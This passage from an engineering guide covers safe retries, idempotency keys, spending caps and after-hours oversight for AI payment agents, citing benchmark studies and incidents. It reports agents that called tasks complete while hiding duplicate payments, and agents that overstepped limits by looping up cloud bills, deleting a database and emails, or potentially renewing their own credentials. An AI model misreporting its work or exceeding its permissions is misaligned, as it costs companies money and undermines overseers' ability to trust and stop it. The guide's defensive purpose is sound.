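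CapLease ensures that the system never issues or starts more than *b* payments under one approval. However, the bank must honour the key for CapLease to guarantee that no more than *b* payments take effect.

Xu and colleagues first measured how often agents repeat a request. They ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome uncertain in four ways, for a total of 10,152 runs. The models requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handoff. A system that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token for all 4,036 repeated requests. CapLease prevented all the duplicates and still allowed every legitimate first action.

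The researchers also ran 12,000 trials in which they killed and restarted the program at various points. No approval exceeded its budget, and actions took effect more than once only when the receiving service ignored the key. The whole procedure added less than a millisecond on average.

A second version kept the approval details on a server and gave the agent's side only a reference to them. It prevented duplicates equally well. A company could therefore get the same protection without adopting CapLease, by using a reliable database that records the same states.

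CapLease has to recognise the same action when its details are written differently, such as "$11,904" and "USD 11904.00". In a test of 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share it failed to recognise from 13.9% to 0.9%. CapLease also depends on tools being labelled correctly. When the researchers labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97% of their 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action.

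CapLease applies the budget to each confirmation, not to each invoice. If the agent asks again on Monday and the manager, having forgotten Friday's approval, confirms, CapLease treats this as a new approval and lets a second payment of $11,904 through. The approval screen should therefore list earlier approvals for the same invoice. If one is still in the prepared state, someone should check with the bank before approving another payment.

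## Retrying a step that may already have worked

Suppose someone has phoned the carton supplier to confirm the new bank account, a manager has approved the payment, and the agent asks the bank to transfer $11,904. Thirty seconds later the bank has not answered, and the harness returns "timed out" to the model. There are three possibilities:

- The bank never carried out the request, perhaps because it never arrived. The supplier is still unpaid, and the agent should try again.
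- The bank made the payment, but its reply got lost. If the agent tries again, the company pays twice.
- The bank is still working on the request. If the agent tries again now, the company pays twice as soon as the bank finishes the original.

The agent receives the same message in all three cases. A server error is hardly more informative, because the bank's software can fail after it has made the payment. The agent will sometimes pay a supplier twice if it retries after every timeout, and will sometimes leave one unpaid if it never retries.

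### Idempotency keys and checking first

Programs that send messages over unreliable networks usually resend each message until the receiver acknowledges it. Engineers call this *at-least-once delivery*, because every message should get through but some arrive several times. If the sender never resends, there are no duplicates, but some messages are lost. To make each payment take effect exactly once, companies usually resend the request as often as necessary and have the receiver recognise the copies.

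Idempotency keys let a system recognise repeated requests. According to *Advanced error handling* by Stripe, a payment company, Stripe responds to a repeated request with the same key by returning the saved result of the original. If the key is the same but the amount has changed, Stripe returns an error.

Many services don't accept idempotency keys, but the agent can still check whether the action went through before it retries, for example by looking for the payment in the bank's list of transactions. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, 2026) built a wrapper that attaches keys, checks after each ambiguous failure, and retries only if the action is missing. They tested it with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault rate, agents without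 the wrapper produced duplicates in 72% and 76% of runs. With the wrapper, the rate was 20% on both tasks.

This comparison overstates the wrapper's advantage, because the other agents had instructions to retry without checking. Still, a separate test suggests the check matters more than the retry. A version that checked but never retried completed about 80% of its tasks, compared with about 72% for the full wrapper.

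### What agents do when the outcome is unclear

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested this on a much larger scale, in 25,930 episodes with nine models. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services for billing, email, support tickets, social media posts, database records and software deployment. It makes a chosen call go wrong in one of twelve ways, and each model faces the same faults at the same points. A hidden ledger records every action that took effect. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

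The agents could look up past actions, wait, or ask a simulated operator who knew the truth. Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. The table shows how often the agents nevertheless produced a duplicate:

| What happened to the request | What the agent received | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect and the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
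| It took effect but the service reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in progress | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

(The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned episodes, so the pooled figures leave it out.)

The frontier models did well after a lost reply because they checked whether the request had gone through before retrying. Checking failed when the request was still in progress, because there was no result to find yet. In 297 of these episodes, the agent resent the request within a minute of the timeout, and 69% ended in a duplicate. In another 123, the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them ended in a duplicate.

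Nearly all of those 123 were using a service whose list of past actions updated slowly. The documentation stated the delay, and the agents waited that long after the error. But the delay began only when an action completed, and the original request had not completed yet. Agents that never resent the request produced duplicates in 1% of 84 episodes.

Some models were more cautious than others when a request was still in progress. GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of episodes, GPT-6 Sol in 46% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. When the network delivered a request twice, rates of duplication hardly differed between models, because the agent received an ordinary success message and had no decision to make. Only a key on the original request could have prevented those duplicates.

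In the study, when an immediate check could reveal the outcome, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the service's interface for 30%. When a check could not reveal it, the shares were 8% and 81%. A company that pays for a better model should therefore expect fewer duplicates after lost replies, but only a modest improvement for requests still in progress.

Being able to check whether a request worked can even increase duplicates. After requests that had taken effect or were about to, frontier models produced duplicates in 28% of episodes where they could consult an up-to-date list, 31% where the list was slow, and 13% where there was no list. Without a list, they asked the operator in 87% of cases, while agents with a list trusted it when they should have asked. The operator always answered correctly within 15 simulated minutes, which is better than a company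 can expect from its accounts department on a Friday evening.

Instructions helped somewhat. Removing the sentence that asked for each action to happen exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% where a check could reveal the outcome, and from 58% to 71% where the request was still in progress. Weaker models accounted for most of the first increase.

### Why checking cannot be enough

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that checking alone cannot always prevent duplicates, however good the model. The proof applies to a service without keys, where every successful request creates a new payment.

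Suppose a request times out at *t₀*. In situation A, the bank never executes it, while in situation B, the bank executes it after a delay of *δ*. Let *λ* be the time a completed payment takes to appear in the bank's list.

1. Take any policy that is certain to get the payment made in situation A within time *T*. The original request will never go through, so the policy must send another one by *t₀ + T*.
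2. Now suppose that the delay in situation B is longer than *T + λ*. Up to the moment when the policy sends its second request, every check gives the same result in both situations. The agent therefore sends a second request in situation B too.
3. The bank later executes the original as well, and the company has paid twice.

For example, suppose the policy is to wait ten minutes, check whether the payment went through, and pay again if it didn't. If the first request spends eleven minutes in the bank's queue, the check will miss it and the payment can be made twice. A longer wait fails in the same way when the delay is longer than the wait.

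There are three ways to avoid this problem. First, if the bank guarantees that no request stays in progress longer than *Δ*, the agent can wait until *t₀ + Δ + λ* and then check, but few services publish such a limit. Second, the agent can ask a person and accept that the task may not finish. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only policies that always finish in situation A. Third, the bank can accept keys. Every copy of the request then carries the same key, so at most one takes effect, and resending until the bank acknowledges ensures that one does.

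### How well waiting works

The same study measured the downsides of waiting before a retry. It added a program that waited a fixed time after the original request, checked whether the action had gone through, and repeated the request only if it had not. In one set of tests, every delayed request completed after 90 seconds. In another, the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Method | No duplicate, 90-second delay | No duplicate, varying delay | Average time with varying delay |
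|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys attached automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works well when the delay is short and known. With the 90-second delay, a two-minute wait also reached 99%, better than keys as the agents used them. When delays varied, even an hour's wait did worse than keys. The researcher chose the range of delays, so the percentages would differ at a real bank. A company that knows its own bank's longest processing time may do better by waiting than the results in the right-hand columns.

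### What keys fixed, and what they left

In LIMBO's ordinary version, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed a key accepted one. When the study made all eleven accept keys and changed nothing else, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across all the faults tested with four models. They fell from 61% to 9% for requests still in progress and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being specifically told to.

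The remaining duplicates occurred because agents omitted or changed the keys. In 432 cases, an agent resent an in-progress request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases, the agent had sent the original request without a key, so a key on the retry could not help, and 68% ended in a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

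Duplicate rates were similar across GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, at 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal harness. But a harness that silently retried timeouts and server errors cut the share of episodes completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%, because it repeated the action before the model could check whether the first attempt had worked.

A safeguard meant to prevent duplicates also backfired when requests were still in progress. The model was told that any identical retry would be checked before it was allowed, but the check could not detect those requests either. As a result, GPT-6 Sol retried more often and asked the operator in 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The description of a safeguard given to a model should not overstate the protection it provides.

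People would rarely have learned of the duplicates from the agents. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no uncertain outcomes, although its report had a field for them. An accounts department should therefore check its bank statement against its invoices every day, whatever the agent reports, and request a refund for each duplicate payment.

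### Three studies with other designs

LIMBO leaves most decisions to the model. UndoBench, by Sah and colleagues, gives the retrying to a fixed program. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, isolate a single decision and ask whether the evidence justified it. Zhu and colleagues test whether advice helps a model finish the job. Their headline figures measure different things:

| Study | Who decides on a retry | What goes wrong | What the main score counts |
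|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* | The model, within a task of up to 40 calls | Twelve kinds of fault | Duplicates in the ledger |
| Sah and colleagues | A fixed program around the model | Mainly a lost reply | Recovery on tasks that the agent completes without a fault |
| Liu and colleagues | The model, once | A timeout with an inconclusive check | Whether the model reuses the valid key |
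| Zhu and colleagues | The model, behind a safety check | Unclear outcomes and half-finished tasks | Tasks that the evidence shows to be safely complete |

Sah and colleagues ran each task twice under the same settings, once normally and once with the reply to a completed action lost. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, succeeded in 83.54% of normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the run with the lost reply also succeeded only 46.72% of the time. Plain retrying produced duplicates in 53% of trials.

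These results are weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the program around them did the retrying. Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested in both this study and LIMBO. It had duplicates in 66% of trials when a program retried for it, compared with 14% in LIMBO, where it could decide whether to retry, across lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches. The tasks differ, so some of the gap may have other causes, but the gap is consistent with LIMBO's own result for silent retries.

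Keys made a small difference at first because only three of the twelve services acted on them. On those three, every agent that could do the task recovered without duplicates. In later runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the researchers made all twelve services honour keys, and recovery rose from 33% to 97%. A key is useless if the service ignores it, so the company should check by sending the same request twice in the provider's test system and counting the payments.

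When a call failed before anything had happened, plain retrying recovered 78% of tasks with the two later models and caused no duplicates. When a fault interrupted a task halfway, neither plain retrying nor keys recovered any of the four workflows tested. Checking first recovered one, where a public lookup showed which part had finished. This is a reason for the invoice agent to send forty payments as forty requests, each with its own key. If it sent them as one batch and the connection failed, someone would have to work out which suppliers the bank had paid.

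### When a retry is justified

Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a retry is justified only if the service guarantees that the key in the new request prevents a second effect, or if the agent's observations establish for certain that the original request has not taken effect and no longer can.

Suppose the bank's list shows no payment, but the list may be out of date. The original payment may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded without appearing yet. A retry without a valid key does no harm in the first case and pays twice in the other two. A study that counts only duplicate payments would treat the first case as a success, but under this rule the retry was unjustified there too.

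The researchers then tested whether wording affects a model's choice of key. They gave three OpenAI models the valid original key and, in some versions, an extra key that would not prevent a duplicate. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the extra key as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt described it as an "Alternative key string". With three other phrasings of each description, Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 and 113 of 120 decisions, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time in the original test.

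All the decisions concerned four software tasks, and the researchers chose the phrasings, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. But a stray key could easily appear in an agent's history, for example in the log of another payment.

How an agent handles a single decision may also not predict how it handles a whole task. In one of Liu and colleagues' additional tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, a model of the same name produced duplicates in 65% of episodes where a request was still in progress. The tasks and settings differed, but a model that holds back once may still resend the request a few steps later, when the task remains unfinished. Companies should therefore test agents on complete tasks.

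### Whether advice helps

Zhu and colleagues simulated tasks that included unclear outcomes, expired keys and half-finished work. Two local models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed each action, and a safety check blocked any action that could add a violation in any possible situation. The models saw only the available evidence in one condition, and also saw a planning program's recommendation for the next step in the other.

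The models reached a certified completion in 30 of 58 episodes with recommendations and in 9 of 58 without. A completion was certified if the evidence established that the task was complete and nothing still in progress could spoil it. The same safety check applied to both groups, so the recommendations mainly helped the models find a permitted way forward. The recommendations also reduced blocked unsafe proposals from 317 to 123.

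The advice may not have to come from a planner. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 cases. Two of the simpler methods followed fixed rules. The planner used about 9.5 seconds of computing time across those cases, while each simpler method used less than 0.2. The planner also had a list of every possible outcome of each request, which no real bank supplies. Nobody tested whether advice from the fixed rules would have helped the language models as much. Still, written rules look like the sensible place for a company to start.

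### A procedure for the invoice agent

The harness should follow the procedure itself, because ordinary code applies it in the same way every time. Before the first attempt, it creates a key for the payment and saves it. Its next step then depends on the bank's answer. The table assumes that the bank accepts keys and follows rules like Stripe's:

| Answer | State of the payment | Next step |
|---|---|---|
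| Invalid details or missing permission | Usually rejected before it started | Don't repeat the request until someone has dealt with the cause |
| Too many requests | Not started | Wait, then resend with the same key |
| A request with this key is still running | In progress | Wait, then resend with the same key |
| Timeout or lost connection | Unknown | Resend with the same key and the same details |
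| Server error | Unknown | Look up the payment, and never switch to a new key |

After a server error, the harness has to look up whether the payment went through, because Stripe saves most of these error responses too. Resending the request with the same key may return the same error even if the payment succeeded. Providers differ on this, so someone has to read the bank's rules before launch.

Sometimes the agent needs to change a payment whose outcome is unknown. Suppose it requested $12,400, received a timeout, and then learned that the correct amount was $11,904. The old key won't work with the new amount, and with a new key the bank might pay both amounts. Before using a new key, the harness must establish that the original request failed and is no longer running.

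If the bank does not accept keys, the harness looks for the payment in the bank's records. The search should use a unique reference, such as the invoice number, since the company may have paid the same supplier the same amount last month. If the payment is there, the harness records it as made. If it is missing, the harness can retry only if the bank guarantees a maximum processing time. The harness waits for that time, counted from the original request, plus the delay before payments appear in the records. It then checks again and retries if the payment is still missing. If the bank offers no such guarantee, the harness refers the case to a person.

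It also asks a person when the key is about to expire or the permitted attempts have run out. Meanwhile, the agent can carry on with other invoices. Zhu and colleagues list what such a request for help should contain: the original requests, the effects that are known, the outcomes that remain possible, the work still to do, the permitted next steps and the resources already used. For the cartons, this could be a short note:

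> We asked the bank at 6.52 pm on Friday to pay $11,904 for the carton invoice and received no reply. The payment is not in the bank's list, but it may still be in progress. Please confirm with the bank whether it went through before paying this invoice again.

A message such as "Payment failed, retry?" would invite the second payment.

### One key for each intended payment

The key should identify the payment the company intends to make and stay the same however many requests that takes. Models don't handle the key reliably. In LIMBO, they sometimes omitted or changed it, and a label could lead Luna to the wrong key. A model may also lose the key when the harness shortens the model's history. The harness should therefore attach the key itself and replace any key the model supplies.

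Harnesses can get this wrong too. Sah and colleagues calculate the key from the task, the tool and its arguments, so two identical calls within a task get the same key. If the company owed a supplier $5,952 for each of two deliveries and the agent paid both in one task, the bank could treat the second payment as a copy of the first. Including an invoice number in the arguments would prevent this. Mansoor and colleagues include a block of time in the calculation, so a retry in the next block could get a new key and pay again.

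A safer key combines details from the company's own record of the payment, such as the invoice number and an instalment number. A random key works equally well if the harness stores it with that record. Either way, the harness should save the key before it sends the first request. If it crashed after sending the request but before saving the key, it would restart with no record of a payment that the bank might be making. Any other agent that takes over the invoice needs the same key.

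Keys also expire. Stripe's older interface keeps them for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, while its newer one has a 30-day window. *Idempotent requests*, from the billing software company Chargebee, gives a window of only 30 minutes. After a key expires, repeating the request with the same key can create a second payment.

If a payment times out on a Friday evening, the 24-hour rule means its key may stop working on Saturday evening, before the accounts staff return. If someone clicks "retry" on Monday morning, the bank may treat the request as new. After 24 hours, Stripe advises using neither the old key nor a new one until someone has established what happened. The harness should therefore store the expiry time with the key and disable automatic retries before the key expires.

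### Stacked retries

Several programs between the model and the bank may each retry on their own. Suppose the model requests the payment three times. Each time, the harness makes three attempts, and in each attempt the software library that contacts the bank sends the request three times. The bank receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives an example in which five layers with three tries each multiply the load on a struggling database by 243.

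If all 27 requests took effect and only the replies got lost, the company would pay $321,408 for its cartons. If the requests all shared one key, it would pay only once. But many libraries create keys automatically, and a library that creates a new key each time the harness calls it prevents duplicate payments only among the three attempts it makes in that call. The 27 requests would then carry nine different keys and could produce nine payments.

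Automatic retries are easy to overlook. Cloudflare's *Retries* describes a toolkit for building agents that tries every scheduled or queued task up to three times by default. One of its examples allows five attempts for a queued email. If the code fails just after sending it, the customer may receive several copies. If the last attempt fails, the toolkit logs the error and drops the task from the queue, so a company that wants to follow up on failed tasks has to keep its own list.

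The Amazon Builders' Library recommends retrying at a single point in most cases, and treats actions with side effects as unsafe to retry unless the service makes repeats harmless. For the invoice agent, the harness should do the retrying because it holds the key, and the company can set the software library to one attempt. If the model requests the same payment again, the harness can return the payment's current status without contacting the bank.

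### Backoff, budgets and circuit breakers

Retries also add load to a service that may already be failing from overload. To limit this, programs wait longer after each failure (*exponential backoff*). They also make each wait partly random (*jitter*), so that a thousand clients that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires both of every program that calls another service over the network.

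AWS's *Retry behavior* gives a formula for the wait before retry number *n*, counting from zero:

wait = random number between 0 and 1 × the smaller of 20 seconds and (base × 2ⁿ)

The base is 1 second if the service refused the request because of too much traffic, and 0.05 seconds for most other temporary faults, including timeouts. With AWS's usual limit of three attempts, the two waits after a timeout total at most 0.15 seconds. These settings are new in 2026, and customers still have to switch them on. Such short waits are fine for reading data, but they don't resolve an ambiguous payment, because a request in progress at the timeout will probably still be in progress a tenth of a second later.

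A *retry budget* limits the total number of retries across many requests. In AWS's version, each client starts with 500 tokens. A retry uses 14 tokens after a temporary fault, or 5 if the service refused the request because of too much traffic. A successful retry returns the tokens it used, and a request that succeeds on the first attempt adds one token. If every request fails with a temporary fault, the budget allows 35 retries. After that, the client reports each failure immediately, without retrying, until successful requests refill the budget.

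The budget never blocks a first attempt, which is a serious gap for payments. Suppose the bank's system stops replying while the invoice agent has 300 invoices to pay. Even without retrying, the agent could request all 300 payments and leave someone to check by hand whether each one went through.

A *circuit breaker* closes this gap by stopping all calls to a service once failures pass a threshold. Amazon Builders' Library favors budgets over circuit breakers, because a system that switches abruptly between two modes is hard to test and may take longer to recover. That preference makes sense for a website that has to answer customers within a second, but most supplier payments can wait an hour. If the harness stopped after five unclear outcomes in a row, staff would have five payments to check. The harness should request an account balance to find out whether the bank is working again, since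 repeating that request cannot pay anyone twice.

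## Running agents outside working hours

When a harness stops after five unclear payments, someone still has to phone the bank about them. On a Friday evening, the accounts staff have gone home and the engineer responsible for the payment system may be out of reach. The supplier's office and the bank's payments desk are probably closed. The agent works as fast as it did at noon, but people take longer to notice a mistake, and whoever notices it may lack the authority to fix it.

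The safety of running an agent depends more on whether someone is watching it than on the time of day. A company with accounts staff on a night shift can run one more safely at 3 am than a small firm can at 3 pm when its only bookkeeper is away.

Nights and weekends carry one extra risk, because some attackers prefer them. The security company Sophos (2026) analysed 661 incidents and found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware and carried out 79% of data theft outside business hours. But 76% of all hours fall outside a 40-hour working week, so the figure for data theft is close to what random timing would produce.

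The Russian security firm Bi.Zone reported that 37% of ransomware encryptions happened on Sundays, compared with the 14% expected if they were spread evenly over the week (CNews, *Bi.Zone*, 2026). The 15 public holidays of 2025 made up 4% of the year but accounted for more than 18% of encryptions. The attackers had typically been inside the company's systems for about 40 days by then, so they could choose when to encrypt.

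Many companies make it easier to attack at weekends and holidays by reducing their security monitoring. In a Semperis survey covered by Help Net Security's *The weekend is prime time for ransomware* (2025), 78% of respondents cut their monitoring staff by at least half at those times. SC Media's *Ransomware leak posts show weekday peak, October spikes* covers the days when gangs announce their victims, not the days when they attack, so its weekday peak doesn't contradict this pattern. None of these figures covers forged invoices, but a fraudster who wants a payment to go unnoticed has the same reason to write on a Friday evening.

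### Estimating the exposure

A company can roughly estimate what an unwatched period might cost:

expected loss = actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent × share of actions that are wrong × loss per wrong action

Suppose an agent makes 20 payments an hour and gets 2% of them wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company €1,500. The expected loss is €600 an hour.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Payments | Expected wrong payments | Expected loss |
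|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 0.1 | €150 |
| A 14-hour night | 280 | 5.6 | €8,400 |
| A 62-hour weekend | 1,240 | 24.8 | €37,200 |

These are averages. About 90% of the time, the five payments made in 15 minutes contain no mistake and nothing is lost. Occasionally there is a mistake and €1,500 is lost.

The estimate is most useful for comparing arrangements. Cutting the response time from 62 hours to 15 minutes reduces the expected loss by a factor of 248. To achieve the same reduction with a better model, the company would need one that got only 0.008% of payments wrong.

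The calculation assumes the agent works at a steady pace. An agent that runs out of invoices by 8 pm will cost less than the estimate, and one that gets stuck in a loop may cost far more. The estimate is also most reliable when mistakes are scattered. If the agent misreads a rule that applies to every invoice in the batch, all 280 payments that night could be wrong, at a cost of €420,000.

The response time is the easiest number to get wrong. The company should count the hours until someone would probably discover the problem and stop the agent. A 15-minute response begins with an alert, and a payment to the wrong account may not trigger one because it looks like a success. Even on Monday, staff may not discover the mistake until they check the bank statement. The loss per mistake can also grow in that time, since a fraudster who has had the money all weekend has probably moved it.

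Agents can do damage faster than anyone can respond. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left developers almost no chance to step in, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. Only a restriction already in place could have prevented it.

### Loops and runaway bills

An agent can also cost a company money just by running, because the company pays for the model and any computers the agent rents. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. The agent ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

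Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a post on an AI vendor's blog, adds that the agent was reconciling a ledger at a financial services company. It found a corrupted empty value, the tool that should have formatted the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. At that pace, the bill would have reached about $12,500 even if someone had responded in 15 minutes.

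A much cheaper incident shows more clearly how a loop begins. Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* describes an agent that started up every 30 minutes to confirm that it was still running. The file meant for its instructions at each startup was empty. Another file contained an instruction to look for tasks proactively, and a third contained an instruction to check the length of its history after every reply, which made the history longer each time. Between 2.47 and 5.24 am on 29 March 2026, the agent read files, ran commands and edited its own notes, at a cost of $1.29, about 43 times the expected daily amount. The owner replaced the empty file with an instruction to reply that all was well, removed the other two instructions, and later moved the check to a separate small model.

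*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a first-hand account of the behaviour of an agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill in May 2026. DN42 is a hobbyist network where people practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May, the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. Its operator had given it until the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

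InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. The agent decided it needed five large servers, then applied its setup template repeatedly, which created duplicates. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. The network members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

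Lan Tian did not run the AWS account, so the amount presumably comes from the operator. Lan Tian also describes efforts to waste the agent's traffic and trap it, which may have added to the bill.

Attackers with stolen keys can spend even faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that an attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. A spending limit in the company's harness would not have helped, because a thief with the key does not use that harness, so the limit has to apply to the account that pays for the calls.

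### Caps that actually stop the agent

The exposure estimate gives an average loss, while a cap sets an upper limit. If the invoice agent can pay out at most $20,000 overnight across all its sessions, no loop or misread rule can make it pay out more. A cap on the number of payments also limits how many mistakes staff will have to trace.

Many spending controls only send a warning, often a late one. InfoQ notes that AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. If an agent starts a large server, a log of its actions shows this within minutes. The company can therefore set alerts on the action instead of the cost, or block the agent's account from starting large servers.

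A cap also fails if it resets itself, so an overnight cap should stay in force until a person raises it. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* describes how Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, ran up that bill while coding with an agent over a weekend. His account bought another $1,000 of credit whenever the balance ran low, without requiring his approval.

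Limiting calls per minute is not enough by itself, because calls can become more expensive. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example from OWASP, a software security organisation, in which the cost of each turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100 as the agent's history grows, although no single request looks excessive. The article also covers a simulation by the security company Forcepoint, in which a poisoned source kept feeding new topics to a research agent. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls, stopping only because the researchers had set that maximum for the demonstration. It made only one call when they added a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker.

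Few companies seem to have such controls. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of people who manage technology spending at large companies. Only 32% had a control that automatically stops an agent stuck in a loop. Almost all (97%) said an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity, and 36% said this had materially affected their budget or operations. The 36% is more informative, because Cognizant sells AI services and the 97% includes minor overruns.

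A retry budget might not catch these loops, because each call may be a new attempt at the problem rather than a repeat of a failed request. A better test for the invoice agent is whether it is making progress. If it has made 50 calls about one invoice without changing the invoice's status, the harness should set that invoice aside.

### What an unattended agent may do

The company can also narrow the agent's permissions when nobody is available. For the invoice agent, these could depend on who could step in:

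| Action | Someone is watching | Someone is on call | Nobody is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and match invoices | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Make a small payment to a known account | Allowed | Allowed under a low hourly cap | Queued |
| Pay a new account | Needs approval | Queued | Queued |
| Write to a supplier | Allowed | Draft only | Draft only |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Needs approval | Refused | Refused |

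Practitioners make similar distinctions. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe told Goldman that an agent could reasonably scan messages or track news while he slept, but he was not sure he would let it answer customer feedback.

Most suppliers allow weeks for payment, so an accounts department loses little by holding an agent's payments until staff arrive. The agent can still spend the night reading and matching invoices and preparing payments. The gateway or payment system has to enforce the hold, for example by refusing the agent's daytime credential overnight.

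### On-call staff and the power to stop

Financial firms faced this problem before companies had AI agents. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers algorithmic trading, requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time whenever they are sending orders to the market, so the duty also applies outside office hours if an algorithm is active then. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithm, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. A firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

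Another of its rules, which suits runaway agents especially well, requires the trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Supplier payments do not need five-second alerts, but a similar limit on repeated calls would have stopped the accounting agent long before its 15,000th call.

People on duty also need to know what to do when a system fails. On the morning of Wednesday 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. A technician had failed to install new software on one of the company's eight order-routing servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally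 did not read them. While trying to fix the error, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made the problem worse.

The person on call for the invoice agent therefore needs an alert that is hard to miss and one simple way to stop payments, such as a button that revokes the agent's payment credential. This control has to work from a phone so that the person doesn't have to run to a computer, as Summer Yue did while her agent was deleting her email.

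The on-call person should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager or knowing what is wrong. If the alarm is false, the payments go out a few hours late. Restarting deserves more care, so the finance manager responsible for the agent should decide when to do it. Stopping the agent doesn't recall payments that the bank has already made, and it may leave it unclear whether others went through. The harness should list the unclear payments for staff to check.

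The on-call person may also fall asleep, or the company may have forgotten to assign one. The company can limit the damage in both cases by making the payment credential expire every two hours unless the on-call person renews it. If nobody renews it, payments stop. In the earlier example, this would reduce the expected loss from an unwatched period to €1,200, provided the bank refuses expired credentials.

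The system that issues the credential must be separate from the agent, or the agent might renew its own credential. A person who taps "renew" every two hours may stop paying attention, so the renewal screen should show what the agent has paid since the last check-in, with unusual payments first, and include a question about one of them.

### Approval requests that nobody answers

If the agent asks for approval of the carton payment at 6.50 on Friday evening and the manager doesn't see the request, some systems will leave it open. Conductor's *Failure semantics for AI agents*, documentation for a program that runs multi-step workflows, states that a task waiting for a person never times out unless the developer sets a limit. When that limit passes, the workflow can either fail or only log that nobody answered.

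The request for the cartons can wait until Monday, but it should eventually expire, as an approval does. The agent then has to make a new request with current evidence.

If a delay would be expensive, the system should escalate the request to someone else with the authority to decide. An example in Conductor's documentation sends a notice after four hours. As printed, it sends the notice even if the first person has already answered, so a company copying it should add a check for that. The second approver must meet the same conditions as the first. An on-call engineer may be able to stop payments but usually has no authority to approve them.

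The system should never treat silence as approval. Approving by default would keep work moving, but a fraudster could then get an invoice paid by sending it when nobody is checking. Suppose the carton supplier offers a 2% discount for payment by Saturday and neither manager answers. The company would lose the $238 discount by waiting, but it could lose $11,904 by paying the wrong account.

Holding too many requests overnight or over a weekend may leave reviewers with a backlog so long that they tire and approve everything. If an agent queued all 1,240 payments from a 62-hour weekend for individual approval, reviewers would need more than 11 hours to check them at 33 seconds each, the time taken with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If only 5% needed approval, the 62 requests would take about 34 minutes, plus any phone calls to suppliers.

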